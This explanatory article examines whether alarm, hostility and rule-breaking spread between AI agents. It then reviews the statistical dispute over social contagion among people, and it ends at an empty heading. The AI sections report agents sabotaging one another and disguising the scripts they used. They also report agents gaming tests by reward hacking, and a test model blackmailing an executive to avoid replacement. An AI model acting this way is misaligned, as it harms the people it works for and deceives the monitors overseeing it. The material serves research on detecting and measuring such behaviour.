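# Contagion of emotion and behavior between AI agents

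## What it means for a state to spread between AI agents

Contagion between AI agents is the spread of a state or habit, such as alarm, hostility or a readiness to break rules, from one agent to another. The term comes from research on people, where scholars still dispute how far moods and habits spread between friends. The question now matters in practice for AI agents because companies run language models in teams, and several members of a team sometimes become alarmed or start cheating at about the same time.

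Suppose four coding agents are working on one program, and within a few minutes all four are writing that everything is broken and undoing one another's changes. One of them may have hit an error and posted an alarmed message in the team chat, and the other three adopted its tone. That would be contagion, because one agent influenced the others. But each agent may instead have opened the same log full of failed tests and reacted to that. Or the person who set them up may have given all four the same anxious instructions (this is the last chance, nothing may go wrong), so that any small setback was enough to set each of them off. Both of these are cases of shared context, a common cause that moves several agents in the same direction without any influence between them. The outputs look alike in all three cases, but whoever has to fix the problem needs to know the cause, because shutting down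 the chat won't help if the agents are reacting to the log.

"Alarmed" describes what the agents write and do here. It carries no claim that they feel anything.

### Agents, and how one reaches another

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over several steps. It has instructions, tools such as the ability to run code or open files, and sometimes a memory that outlasts the session. At each step the model reads its context, the text that includes its instructions, the exchange so far, the output of its tools and any files it has opened. Its next output depends on that context, on its weights (the numbers set by training) and on some randomness in the choice of words.

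A multi-agent system is a group of such agents that share a task or an environment. In the agent teams of Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic, teammates share a task list, claim work from it and message each other directly. Claude Code also has subagents, which report only to the main agent that started them. Alarm in one subagent could therefore reach another only through the main agent or through a file that both subagents open.

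One agent affects another by changing what gets into the other's context. The most direct way is to send a message. A shared record can also do this, even if the writer addresses nobody. In the coding experiments in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), teams of agents shared a file that listed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. Some teams also had a chat, and in one experiment an agent left written notes, a simple form of memory file, for a fresh agent that took over its work. Public feeds are the least direct channel. On Moltbook, a site modeled on Reddit, AI agents post, comment and vote while people can only look on. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers a month of activity there by some 148,000 agents.

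*How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (Durupinar, 2026) describes a crowd simulation in which agents have simulated faces, voices and bodies. A fixed template turns whatever an agent sees and hears of its neighbors, including screams, into a written description that serves as input for the language model.

Agents can also act on each other's surroundings. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which three copies of the same model each had orders to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly killed the others' processes. An agent can notice this kind of hostility from its own error messages, without another agent insulting it.

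### Four ways to measure a state

Tone is the easiest thing to measure, even across millions of posts, because it requires only the text. Feng and colleagues had a language model label each post and comment as positive, neutral or negative, name its main emotion, and mark whether it contained conflict. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) applied the same general idea to almost 2.9 million Moltbook posts and 1.5 million comments, and found that replies to negative content were most often neutral. But tone can mislead. For example, some of the agents in Anthropic's test gave harmless-sounding names to their process-killing scripts.

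Another way to assess a model's state is to ask it questions. In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4, now an old model, a standard human anxiety questionnaire with 20 items and a total score between 20 and 80. GPT-4's average score was 30.8 with no other text in the context, 67.8 after a story about a traumatic event, and 44.4 when a relaxation exercise followed the story. Neutral text raised the score less than any of the traumatic stories did. Ben-Zion and colleagues note that they use "anxiety" as a metaphor for the answers.

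Scores of this kind may be unreliable. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared them with a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between reading its context and producing its next word. In eight models of 1 to 27 billion parameters, they trained probes, simple detectors that estimate a quantity such as wellbeing or interest from the activations. They also asked for a rating from 0 to 9 at every turn of a conversation. Where ratings and probe readings correlated at all, readings from before the question explained about 2% of the variation in the ratings, and readings from after it explained about 14%. Asking the question shifted the activations by a median of about three standard deviations, and a question about the length of the last reply shifted them just as far. Repeatedly asking a team of agents how alarmed they are may therefore change the states an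 experimenter is trying to measure.

Researchers can also use activations themselves as the measure, as most recent work on emotion inside language models does. In the most detailed study so far, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters with each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. This gave them a direction in the model's activations for each emotion, such as "desperate" or "calm". They then steered the model by adding one of these directions to its activations as it ran. In one test, an AI assistant learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, an early version of the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs.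 Steering towards "desperate" raised the rate to 72%, and steering towards "calm" lowered it to zero.

Steering had a similar effect on reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in the check instead of doing the task. The rate was about 5% when the model was steered away from "desperate" and about 70% when it was steered equally strongly towards it. Sometimes the steered model's text showed no sign of desperation, so a monitor that reads only tone would have missed the cause.

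Other papers have similar findings. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports steering the emotion of a model's text in several languages, and *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering changed behavior in models as small as 124 million parameters. However, *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that some behaviors increase and then decrease as an emotion gets stronger. In the blackmail test, a mild push towards "angry" raised the blackmail rate, but a strong one lowered it because the model exposed the affair to the whole company and had nothing left to threaten with.

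Sofroniew and colleagues found that the activations on a given stretch of text mostly follow the emotion of whoever is speaking there, so a strong "afraid" reading while an agent takes in a frightened message may mainly reflect the sender's emotion. The reading just before the model's own reply correlated more strongly with the emotion of that reply (0.87) than the reading at the end of the user's message did (0.59). They also found no sign of an emotional state that persists in the model's activity from word to word, though the model can pick the emotion up again by looking back at earlier text. An agent's "state" therefore seems to be held largely in its context. Vaid's experiment with notes is consistent with this. Agents that had seen a cheat pass the check were much more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, but most of that difference disappeared when a fresh agent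 took over with only the notes.

The last measure is how often agents do something over many runs. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one wrong test, which correct code would fail, and forbade tricks to get past the tests. 7% of the agents working alone cheated. We can learn little about any single agent from a rate like this, but it is the closest of the four measures to the harm that people worry about.

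### Panic, hostility and permissiveness

These measures make it possible to define loose words such as "panicked". Durupinar counts an agent as panicked when its valence (unpleasant to pleasant) is below 0 and its arousal (calm to activated) is above 0.35, both on scales from −1 to 1. Durupinar chose this cut-off and also how the values are produced. The language model names a target for each value, and the simulator moves the agent's stored value halfway there and puts the result into the agent's next prompt. The score is therefore part of how the agent works, whereas a questionnaire score would only measure something else. This weakens Martorell and Bianchi's objection somewhat, but it also limits the results to agents that keep such a score.

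Feng and colleagues usefully distinguish hostility from general negativity. They treat a post that complains about everything as negative, but count it as conflict only if it is openly antagonistic towards another agent. Sabotage should also count as hostility, whatever the tone of the messages around it.

Permissiveness is an agent's readiness to do or allow what its instructions forbid. The natural measure is how often the agent breaks a stated rule when it has the chance, or how often it approves a teammate's work that breaks one.

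### Contagion as a difference between two counterfactuals

Contagion is a claim about cause, so it needs a comparison with something that did not happen. Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, defines it for people as a contrast between two counterfactual outcomes, and the definition carries over. Let $Y_i^t$ be what agent *i* does at time *t*, say 1 if it writes an alarmed message and 0 if it does not. The contagion effect of agent *j* on agent *i* is then

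$$E\left[\,Y_i^t(j \text{ alarmed at } t-1)\; -\; Y_i^t(j \text{ calm at } t-1)\,\right]$$

where *E* is the average over many runs and everything else up to that point stays the same, the log and the instructions included. Suppose that *i* writes an alarmed message in 80 runs out of 100 when *j* has been alarmed. If the figure is still 78 when *j* has been calm, hardly any of the alarm came from *j*. If it drops to 5, nearly all of it did. The 80 alone, which is all that an observer of the live system would see, fits both cases.

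With four agents, what *i* does may depend on all three of its teammates. Each can be alarmed or calm, which makes eight possible situations, so "the effect of *j*" has no fixed meaning until we specify the states of the other two. Ogburn notes that most studies of human networks have skipped this step. One remedy is to compare what *i* does at two levels of its contacts' average state.

Confounding occurs when a third factor creates an association between two things that people mistake for an effect of one on the other. Ogburn illustrates it with students who gain weight. Pat and Lee become friends because both have had to give up running after an injury, and later both gain weight, Pat first. This is an example of homophily, the tendency of similar individuals to be linked. Cam and Sam share a context, a neighborhood where fast food replaces the grocery store and the gym. Cam gives in at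 once and Sam some months later. In both cases, one friend changes before the other, which looks like influence. Agents can also appear to influence one another if they open the same bad log at different times. Homophily occurs among agents too, for instance when an operator puts agents with the same model and role on one team. There is a formal proof that observing a network is in general not enough to distinguish homophily from influence.

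A real effect of *j* on *i* may still not be the spread of a state. If *j* writes "the database is being deleted, stop everything!" and *i* stops, *i* may have learned something true and acted on it. Testing whether the alarm itself had an effect would require sending the same fact in a flat tone.

A working technique can spread in the same way, and Vaid's data roughly separate the effect of seeing a technique from the effect of being told it is acceptable. When lone agents saw a piece of cheating code with no author or verdict attached, the number that cheated rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Other lone agents saw no cheat, only a sentence stating that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted, and 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had neither the sentence nor any earlier work to see. That permission came from the experimenter's instructions, so it was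 shared context and did not spread between agents. A teammate's accepted cheat in a shared record conveys both the technique and the permission. Vaid also trained a probe on a small open model to detect the statement that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (told outright that cheating was permitted), agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and agents that saw the same code without labels scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so this difference is weak evidence at most.

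### What is peculiar to AI agents

Many agents are copies that run on identical weights and differ only in their contexts and the software around them. Anthropic once started 30 agents on the same game project at the same time, and 18 of them named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". If 18 of 30 human programmers had chosen the same name, we would assume they had talked. Among copies, about that much agreement should be expected without any communication, so matching behavior is much weaker evidence of contagion than it would be among people.

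But identical weights also make part of the problem easier. In human studies, a latent trait, a lasting property that nobody measured, could always explain why two friends behave alike. If two agents with the same weights and instructions behave differently, the cause must be the rest of their contexts, their tools or chance. Context can have a large effect. With the same weights and the same rule against cheating, Vaid's model seldom cheated alone but cheated in nearly every case once a teammate's accepted cheat was on file.

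Operators can also log what agents send and read, so a researcher may know exactly which agent opened which message and when. People who study human networks usually have to guess. The researcher can use the log to determine who was exposed, but not whether the exposure made a difference.

The most useful difference between agents and people here is that agents can be restarted from the same point. Martorell and Bianchi asked each of their rating questions on a side branch of the conversation, then continued from the original, so the questions couldn't affect what came next. A researcher could use the same method with the four coding agents by stopping them just before the alarmed message arrives, replacing it with a calm message containing the same facts, and letting them continue. Both versions would have to be run enough times to average out the randomness. This can't be done with Pat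 and Lee, and with agents it requires a saved copy of everything they could read or change. If a live system has already sent emails or deleted files, no such copy exists of the world outside it.

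## The dispute over contagion in human networks

Researchers can't rerun human lives, so those who study contagion between people have mostly relied on records of what people did. The most famous records come from a long-running health study in Framingham, Massachusetts. Christakis and Fowler (2007), in *The Spread of Obesity in a Large Social Network over 32 Years*, reported that people in the study were 57% more likely to become obese if a friend became obese. A year later they reported that happiness spread as well. Critics replied that their method could find contagion where there was none, and economists, statisticians and epidemiologists soon joined the argument.

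### Obesity and happiness in Framingham

The Framingham Heart Study began examining residents in 1948 and added their children in 1971. To keep track of participants between examinations, the staff recorded each person's relatives and at least one close friend. Christakis and Fowler used these records to build a network. It centered on 5,124 people, mostly the children of the first participants and the children's spouses, and included 12,067 people in total once their ties to others in the study were counted. The study had measured weight at seven examinations between 1971 and 2003. Many friends did not take part in the study, so the network contained an average of only 0.7 friendships for each of the 5,124.

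Christakis and Fowler then fitted a regression. For a person *i* and a friend *j*, with $Y=1$ for obese and $Y=0$ for not obese, it has the form

$$\log\frac{P(Y_i^t=1)}{P(Y_i^t=0)}=\alpha+\beta_1Y_j^{t}+\beta_2Y_j^{t-1}+\beta_3Y_i^{t-1}+\dots$$

where *t* is one examination, *t*−1 is the one before it, and the dots stand for age, sex, education and which examination it was. The coefficient that is supposed to measure contagion is $\beta_1$, and it belongs to the friend's obesity at the *same* examination. The friend's earlier obesity is only a control for homophily: if obese people choose obese friends, the resemblance should already show at the previous examination. The person's own earlier obesity stands in for genes and lasting habits. So the regression asks whether two friends changed together in the years between two examinations, and $\beta_1$ can't tell us which of them changed first.

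Christakis and Fowler acknowledged that friends may change together because something happened to both of them. To rule this out, they compared friendships by who had named whom, since people often named friends who did not name them back. If a person had named the friend, the person's risk of obesity was 57% higher when the friend became obese (95% confidence interval 6% to 123%). If each had named the other, it was 171% higher (59% to 326%). If only the friend had named the person, they found no statistically significant effect. They argued that a shared cause would affect both friends regardless of who named whom, whereas people would take after the friends they esteem. Two other results do not fit a local cause. They found no effect between immediate neighbors, and the effect between friends and relatives was as strong at hundreds of miles as it was nearby.

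Fowler and Christakis (2008), in *Dynamic spread of happiness in a large social network*, applied the same regression to 4,739 of these people. At examinations around 1986, 1996 and 2000, participants had answered four questions about the past week, such as how often they had enjoyed life. They counted as happy only if they had a perfect score. A friend who lived within a mile and became happy raised a person's chance of being happy by 25% (95% confidence interval 1% to 57%). The increase was 63% between mutual friends. It was 12% when the friend had named the person but the person had not named the friend, and that interval included zero.

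This time distance mattered. Friends more than a mile away had no significant effect, while next-door neighbors had an effect of 34%, compared with 8% for spouses who lived together. Fowler and Christakis concluded that moods need frequent contact to spread. But a shared environment would also produce an effect that fades with distance, and in the obesity paper they had treated the lack of fading as evidence against a shared environment. They answered that neighbors elsewhere on the same block, who had similar houses and incomes, showed no significant effect. The time scale is still awkward for a claim about mood, since the questions covered one week and the examinations were roughly four to ten years apart.

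Both papers also reported that clusters extended to friends of friends of friends, a pattern that became known as "three degrees of influence". People were 15% more likely than chance to be happy if someone one step away was happy, 10% at two steps and 6% at three. Fowler and Christakis got these figures by comparing the real network with copies in which they had shuffled happiness at random among the same people. The comparison shows that the clusters didn't arise by chance, but it can't show what produced them, because homophily would also create clusters.

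### Contagious height

Cohen-Cole and Fletcher (2008), in *Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches*, tested the method on traits that friends are unlikely to give each other. Each sample had 4,300 to 5,400 adolescents from a national American survey who had named a friend in the survey. Having a friend with acne was associated with 62% higher odds of acne, and having a friend with headaches was associated with 47% higher odds of headaches. Each extra inch of a friend's height was associated with about a fifth of an inch in the person's own. When they adjusted for the friends' shared surroundings, all three associations shrank and none remained statistically significant.

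*Is Height Contagious?* (Hainmueller, 2009) compares the test to a placebo in medicine. If a method detects an effect where there can't be one, its other findings become doubtful too. The evidence from acne and headaches is weaker than it looks, because the confidence intervals (0.91 to 2.89 for acne and 0.93 to 2.33 for headaches) both include an odds ratio of 1, meaning no association. Headaches may also be a poor placebo, since people might well pick up the habit of complaining about them from friends. The height result is clear evidence that the method can detect contagion where none exists, but it doesn't show how much of the obesity effect is false.

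The mathematician Lyons (2010) attacked the statistics in *The Spread of Evidence-Poor Medicine via Flawed Social-Network Analysis*, beginning with the one-way friendships. The "no significant effect" when only the friend had done the naming was an estimate of 13%, with an interval of roughly −28% to 68%. That interval contains 57%, and the interval around 57% contains 13%. The argument from direction depends on the two effects being different, but the data don't show that they are.

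Lyons argues that even a real difference would prove little. Suppose everyone names the person most similar to them. If Frank names Linda, nobody is more like Frank than Linda is, and the people who name Frank resemble him less. If Linda also names Frank, the two are probably especially alike. This gives the same order that Christakis and Fowler found, with mutual friends first and people who name Frank without being named back last, even though nobody has influenced anybody. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) formally proves that this problem is general.

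Lyons also found that the regression is internally inconsistent. It has one equation for every friendship. Suppose Frank named two friends, one who has just become obese and one who has stayed slim. The two equations give different probabilities that Frank is obese at this examination, unless $\beta_1$ is zero. Taken literally, the model that produced the 57% can therefore hold only if friends have no effect.

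The two sides drew opposite conclusions from the same result about distance. Christakis and Fowler thought that an effect between friends hundreds of miles apart ruled out a shared neighborhood as the cause and pointed to shared norms about weight. Lyons thought it pointed to homophily, because friends who rarely meet have little chance to influence each other but may still be alike. I think homophily explains the result at least as well, since neither paper observed any norms. Lyons argued only that these studies gave no good evidence that obesity and happiness spread, not that they don't spread.

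### The defenders' reply

Cohen-Cole and Fletcher had also studied obesity itself in the adolescent survey and concluded that it did not spread between friends. Fowler and Christakis (2008), in *Estimating peer effects on health in social networks*, answered that the critics had mistaken an imprecise estimate for zero. Three of the critics' five analyses found an effect about the size of Framingham's, and the Framingham estimate lay inside the confidence intervals of all five. The objection is fair, but Lyons later found that Fowler and Christakis had made the same error in their own treatment of the 13%.

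Fowler and Christakis also objected that Cohen-Cole and Fletcher had kept each adolescent's first list of friends for the whole study, so some of the pairs were no longer friends. Using updated lists, they found that each extra point of body-mass index in a named friend was associated with an extra 0.033 of a point in the person who named them. In the other direction, the figure was 0.002. They took this as confirmation that influence runs one way, but each estimate has a standard error of 0.014. If the two estimates are independent, the gap between them is about 1.6 times its standard error, which is too small to rule out chance. The reply also reported simulations in which homophily did not bias the results, but a simulation can only test the kinds of homophily its designers include.

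The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele offered a more careful defense in *Sensitivity Analysis for Contagion Effects in Social Networks* (2011). He calculated how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain each result entirely, rather than assuming that none existed. He found that only a fairly strong hidden cause could explain away the effects for obesity and quitting smoking. The effects for happiness and loneliness were less robust, and a weak hidden cause could account for the apparent effects for acne, headaches and height. This partly answers the placebo test, because the implausible effects are more fragile than the one for obesity. But the analysis starts from the published estimates, so it can't correct them if the underlying model is wrong.

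In 2012, VanderWeele, Ogburn and Tchetgen Tchetgen showed that if researchers use the friend's state from one examination earlier, the contradiction that Lyons found disappears whenever there is no contagion. Researchers can then still use the regression to test whether contagion exists, provided that they control for hidden causes. Its estimate of the size of the effect remains unreliable.

Christakis and Fowler defended their work most fully in a review, *Social Contagion Theory* (2011), which appeared in a statistics journal in 2013. They pointed to other datasets and to experiments on cooperation and voting. They also cited a study of cancer screening that had found only minimal network effects, so the approach does not find contagion everywhere. They granted that the available methods have serious limitations and that their work did not settle the question.

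### How much of the resemblance is influence?

*Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks* (Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan, 2009) quantified the problem with a much larger dataset. It followed 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger for about five months after Yahoo launched a mobile app in July 2007. The app seemed at first to spread by contagion. The share of adopters among an adopter's contacts was five times as high as among other users' contacts, and friends were far more likely to adopt within two days of each other than expected by chance.

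Aral and colleagues had 46 characteristics that Yahoo had recorded for each of these users, including age, location, type of phone and how much news or sport they read. Of the 46, 40 could change from day to day. From these characteristics they estimated each user's probability of having a friend who had adopted. They then paired every user who had such a friend with one who had the same probability but no such friend. If the users with such a friend and their matches adopt at different rates, the recorded characteristics can't easily explain the difference.

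In the first two weeks, people with at least one adopter friend were about nine times as likely to adopt as randomly chosen users, and about three times as likely as their matched partners. Aral and colleagues concluded that the usual methods overestimated influence by 300 to 700%. Homophily accounted for just over half of the adoptions among people with adopter friends, which left at most 49.8% for influence.

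That figure is an upper bound, because the method still counts two friends' adoptions as possible influence if they saw the same advertisement or shared a taste that none of the 46 characteristics reflected. The true share could be much lower. An app may also spread quite differently from a mood.

The matching also removed a pattern that looked like reinforcement. Each additional adopter friend seemed to have more effect than the one before when comparisons were random, but about the same or less when they were matched. The difference arose because people with many adopter friends belonged to especially similar groups. This affects claims of complex contagion, in which a state spreads only when several contacts reinforce it, unlike simple contagion, in which each exposure acts independently. *Spreading of healthy mood in adolescent social networks* (Hill, Griffiths and House, 2015) fitted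 a model of complex contagion to adolescents' moods and found that having enough friends in a healthy mood could halve the probability of developing depression, but found no spread of depression itself. The data were observational, so clusters of similar friends could have produced some of the apparent reinforcement.

### Changing what people see

An experiment avoids most of these difficulties. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, altered the news feeds of 689,003 Facebook users for a week in January 2012. For one group, Facebook hid some of their friends' posts that contained positive words. For another, it hid some that contained negative words, and for control groups it hid posts at random. Because users were assigned to groups at random, homophily and shared events should have affected all the groups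 equally.

People who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive words and more negative ones, and hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. Positive words fell by only about 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the largest effects were about 0.02 standard deviations. A smaller study would probably have missed these effects, but Kramer and colleagues argued that small effects still add up on a platform of Facebook's size.

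The data from Kramer and colleagues don't establish their claim that contagion leads people "to experience the same emotions without their awareness". Software counted emotional words in posts, which can misread "not happy" or a sarcastic "great". More importantly, a person whose friends seem gloomy may hold back a cheerful post out of tact, without feeling gloomier. Simple copying of words is a less likely explanation, because hiding positive posts also increased the use of negative words. But posts carry news as well as feelings, and hiding the positive ones also hid news of friends' weddings and new jobs. The experiment is good evidence that what people read changes what they write, but much weaker evidence that moods spread between them.

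PNAS's *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* recorded questions about whether the users had given informed consent and had a chance to opt out. Such concerns affected later research. In *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, Ferrara and Yang (2015) observed Twitter users instead of manipulating what they saw, so they had to deal with confounding again.

*Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) used rain to approximate an experiment without changing anyone's feed. Rain makes people's posts slightly gloomier, and people's moods don't affect whether it rains. If it rains in New York and posts by New Yorkers' friends in dry cities also turn gloomier, the change probably reached them through the New Yorkers. Economists call an outside influence used in this way an instrument.

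The data covered Facebook users in the 100 largest US cities on 1,180 days between 2009 and 2012. A rainy day reduced positive posts by 1.19% and increased negative ones by 1.16%. Coviello and colleagues then looked at these users' friends in cities where it was not raining. Each additional positive post led to 1.75 more positive posts among the writer's friends, and each additional negative post led to 1.29 more negative ones. These totals are spread across all of a person's friends, so for someone with 200 friends, 1.75 posts is less than a hundredth of a post per friend. This makes the result easier to reconcile with the tiny effects in the Facebook experiment.

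Two checks support the result. Tomorrow's rain did not predict friends' posts today, which it would have if the method were picking up some lasting link between cities. The estimates also barely changed when Coviello and colleagues accounted for posts about the weather. The method still assumes that rain in one city affects friends elsewhere only through the mood of what people post. But a storm in New York can also delay a Chicago friend's flight or spoil a planned visit, which gives that friend a separate reason to complain. The method also can't measure contagion within a city, where most close friends probably live, because everyone there gets the same weather.

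### What the two sides agree on

Christakis and Fowler both co-wrote the rainfall study, which was designed to avoid the homophily problem their critics had raised. Lyons recommended studies of students whose colleges had assigned them roommates at random. Fowler and Christakis had already cited one in which students assigned a mildly depressed roommate became more depressed over three months. So both sides now prefer evidence in which chance, or something like the weather, determines who is exposed, and neither denies that people can influence each other.

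Researchers still disagree about how large the influence is. *The Perils of Peer Effects*, a paper by an economist, concludes that studies that assign people's peers at random have found "little in the way of socially significant causal effects". Coviello and colleagues cite an experiment in which each dollar a person gave led others to give two more, and another on voting in which the indirect effect was about four times the direct one. Both views may be right, since a roommate's influence on grades may differ from a friend's influence on whether someone votes.

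Researchers also still dispute the value of the Framingham results. Lyons sees no evidence of contagion in them, while VanderWeele's analysis gives some support to the obesity result and less to the happiness result. Yet the happiness study is still cited as a standard example. A 2025 review, *Emotions spread like contagious diseases*, presents it as evidence of emotional contagion among adults, although the lower end of the study's confidence interval for nearby friends was an increase of only 1%.

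## Why similarity between neighbors does not prove contagion

Critics of the Framingham studies objected that friends may have been alike before they became friends. The statisticians Shalizi and Thomas showed that if hidden traits affect both who is linked to whom and how those individuals behave, in general no amount of observational data can separate contagion from homophily. They wrote about people, but their proof applies equally to AI agents.

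### A network with no contagion

Suppose a platform has 1,000 agents. Half have anxious instructions and write alarmed messages 60% of the time. The other half have calm instructions and write them 10% of the time. Each agent reads messages from one neighbor with the same type of instructions, and what it reads does not affect it. The table shows how many agents write an alarmed message, grouped by whether their neighbor wrote one a step earlier.

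| Agent's instructions | Alarmed, if neighbor was alarmed | Alarmed, if neighbor was calm |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious | 180 of 300 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Calm | 5 of 50 (10%) | 45 of 450 (10%) |
| All agents | 185 of 350 (53%) | 165 of 650 (25%) |

Among agents with the same type of instructions, alarm is equally common whether the neighbor is alarmed or calm. In the bottom row, alarm is twice as common among agents with alarmed neighbors because more of those agents have anxious instructions. Of the 350 agents with alarmed neighbors, 300 have anxious instructions, compared with 200 of the 650 with calm neighbors.

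A second platform could have identical agents and alarm that does spread between them. There, an agent becomes alarmed 53% of the time after reading an alarmed neighbor and 25% of the time after reading a calm one. The overall rate of alarm settles at 35%, and both that rate and the bottom row of the table are the same as on the first platform, so the operators can't tell from that row which platform they are running. But muting every alarmed message would reduce alarm on the second platform and leave it unchanged on the first.

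### The causal graph

Shalizi and Thomas generalize the argument with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The graph has three kinds of variable. $X_i$ stands for the lasting, unmeasured traits of individual *i*. $A_{ij}$ is 1 if *i* is linked to *j* and 0 if not. $Y_i(t)$ is what *i* does at time *t*.

Arrows run from $X_i$ and $X_j$ to $A_{ij}$, because traits affect who links to whom. Each individual's traits also have arrows to that individual's behavior at every time, and past behavior has an arrow to present behavior. Contagion would be one more arrow, from $Y_j(t-1)$ to $Y_i(t)$, which can exist only if the two are linked. Without that arrow, *j*'s earlier behavior still predicts *i*'s present behavior, for three reasons:

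1. *j*'s earlier behavior is a clue to *j*'s traits.
2. Since *i* and *j* are linked, *j*'s traits are a clue to *i*'s traits.
3. *i*'s traits affect what *i* does now.

Together these make up the path

$$Y_j(t-1)\leftarrow X_j\rightarrow A_{ij}\leftarrow X_i\rightarrow Y_i(t)$$

On the first platform, the instructions of two randomly chosen agents are unrelated, but if two agents are linked, we can work out one's instructions from the other's. The link is a common effect of both agents' traits, which statisticians call a collider. Looking only at cases where a common effect has occurred creates an association between its causes, even if they are otherwise unrelated. Any comparison between neighbors does this because it leaves out unlinked pairs.

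A causal effect is identifiable if two processes that differ in that effect always produce different data. Contagion is not identifiable here, because the two platforms differ in contagion but produce the same data. A larger sample would give more precise estimates of the 53% and the 25% but would not help tell the platforms apart. Shalizi and Thomas add that the problem remains even if every relationship in the graph is linear with independent noise.

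### Past behavior and one-way links

Comparing only agents that behaved alike in the past may not remove the false effect. On the first platform, among agents that were calm at the previous step, 46% are now alarmed if the neighbor was alarmed, and 18% if the neighbor was calm. Among agents that were alarmed, the figures are 59% and 46%. The false effect remains because a single observation is a weak clue to an agent's instructions, so the neighbor's state still provides information about them.

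In this example, a longer history of ten earlier observations would let a researcher guess the type of about 97% of the agents correctly, and the false effect would nearly disappear. But this works only because the instructions have the same effect at every step. Ogburn points out that a trait may instead affect how behavior changes over time. Suppose two linked agents have both been told to raise the alarm if the job is unfinished after an hour. The instruction doesn't affect their behavior during the first hour, and then one raises the alarm shortly after the other. Similarity can also affect how strong a link is and how long it lasts, and researchers can't learn that from past behavior either.

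As a check, Christakis and Fowler compared the effect of a friend whom a person had named with the effect of someone who had named that person. Shalizi and Thomas tested this comparison in a simulation of 400 people who did not influence each other. Each person had a hidden trait between 0 and 1 and was more likely to know people with similar values. Everyone named one acquaintance as a friend, preferring those near the middle of the scale. Each person's behavior depended only on their own trait and rose faster in people with higher values.

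They ran this simulation 5,000 times. The difference between the two coefficients was positive in about 77% of runs, when a sound test would have given about half. The coefficient for the named friend was negative in 4,010 runs, so the simulation reproduces the asymmetry better than it reproduces the Framingham effects. Reproducing the asymmetry is enough to undermine the check. An asymmetry too large for homophily to produce could still be evidence of influence, but nobody had worked out how large it would have to be.

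The false asymmetry arises only if the people whom others name differ systematically from those who name them, and the trait's relationship to behavior varies across the trait's range. The first condition is likely in agent teams, because one-way links often connect different roles. A main agent that many subagents read usually has different instructions from theirs.

### When contagion makes a harmless trait look like a cause

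Contagion can also be mistaken for the effect of a shared trait. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network in which everyone had one of two fixed traits and mostly knew people with the same trait. A coin flip decided each person's initial choice between two options, so the choice had nothing to do with the trait. At each step, a randomly picked person copied a random neighbor's choice or, very occasionally, chose the opposite.

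After 3,000 steps, one option had become typical of one group. A standard regression found a statistically significant association between trait and choice, although the trait had no effect on anyone's choice. During a single run, the association reversed and became significant in the other direction. In a network where people formed links regardless of the trait, the association deviated much less from zero.

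This matters when comparing AI models. Suppose agents running on two companies' models share a platform, and agents on the same model mostly read each other. If one agent happens to find a way to cheat and others copy it, cheating may become common among the agents on one model and stay rare among the rest. An evaluator might conclude that the first model is more inclined to cheat. Restarting the whole platform several times would help check this. If the model is the cause, the same model should cheat more each time, but if copying is the cause, the pattern should vary from run to run.

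### Group averages and the reflection problem

The economist Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, had found a related problem that arises even when no trait is hidden. Researchers often know only how a group behaves on average, for example how many students drop out of a school. Suppose a person's behavior *y* depends on the group's average behavior $\bar y$ and on a characteristic *z* of the person:

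$$y=\beta\bar y+\gamma z+u$$

Here *u* is chance variation that averages out to zero, and β is the social effect that researchers want to know. Averaging the equation over the group gives $\bar y=\beta\bar y+\gamma\bar z$, and therefore

$$\bar y=\frac{\gamma\bar z}{1-\beta}$$

So the group's average behavior is its average characteristics multiplied by a constant. If everyone in a group has the same *z*, we can estimate only the ratio $\gamma/(1-\beta)$ from the data, and many combinations of β and γ fit equally well.

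Suppose teams of agents with anxious instructions score 40 points higher on an alarm scale than teams with calm instructions. The instructions may add all 40 points, with no effect from teammates. But the instructions could also add only 20 points while each agent takes on half of its team's average, since 20/(1 − 0.5) is also 40. If every team has the same mix of agents, all the teams have the same average, so researchers have no differences between teams to compare. Manski concluded that researchers can estimate β only if group membership and personal characteristics are "moderately" related.

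Researchers also have to know which group matters to each person. Manski showed that data on student achievement can fit a model in which students match the achievement of others with the same ability and ethnicity, and ability has no direct effect. The same data can fit a model in which other students have no effect. In a later lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), Manski compared this to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same time. Someone who knew nothing about optics could not tell which one caused the other to move.

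Records of which agent read which message remove much of this uncertainty about groups and let researchers study individual links instead of averages. But Shalizi and Thomas showed that individual links are not enough to prove contagion if traits remain hidden.

### Shared environment

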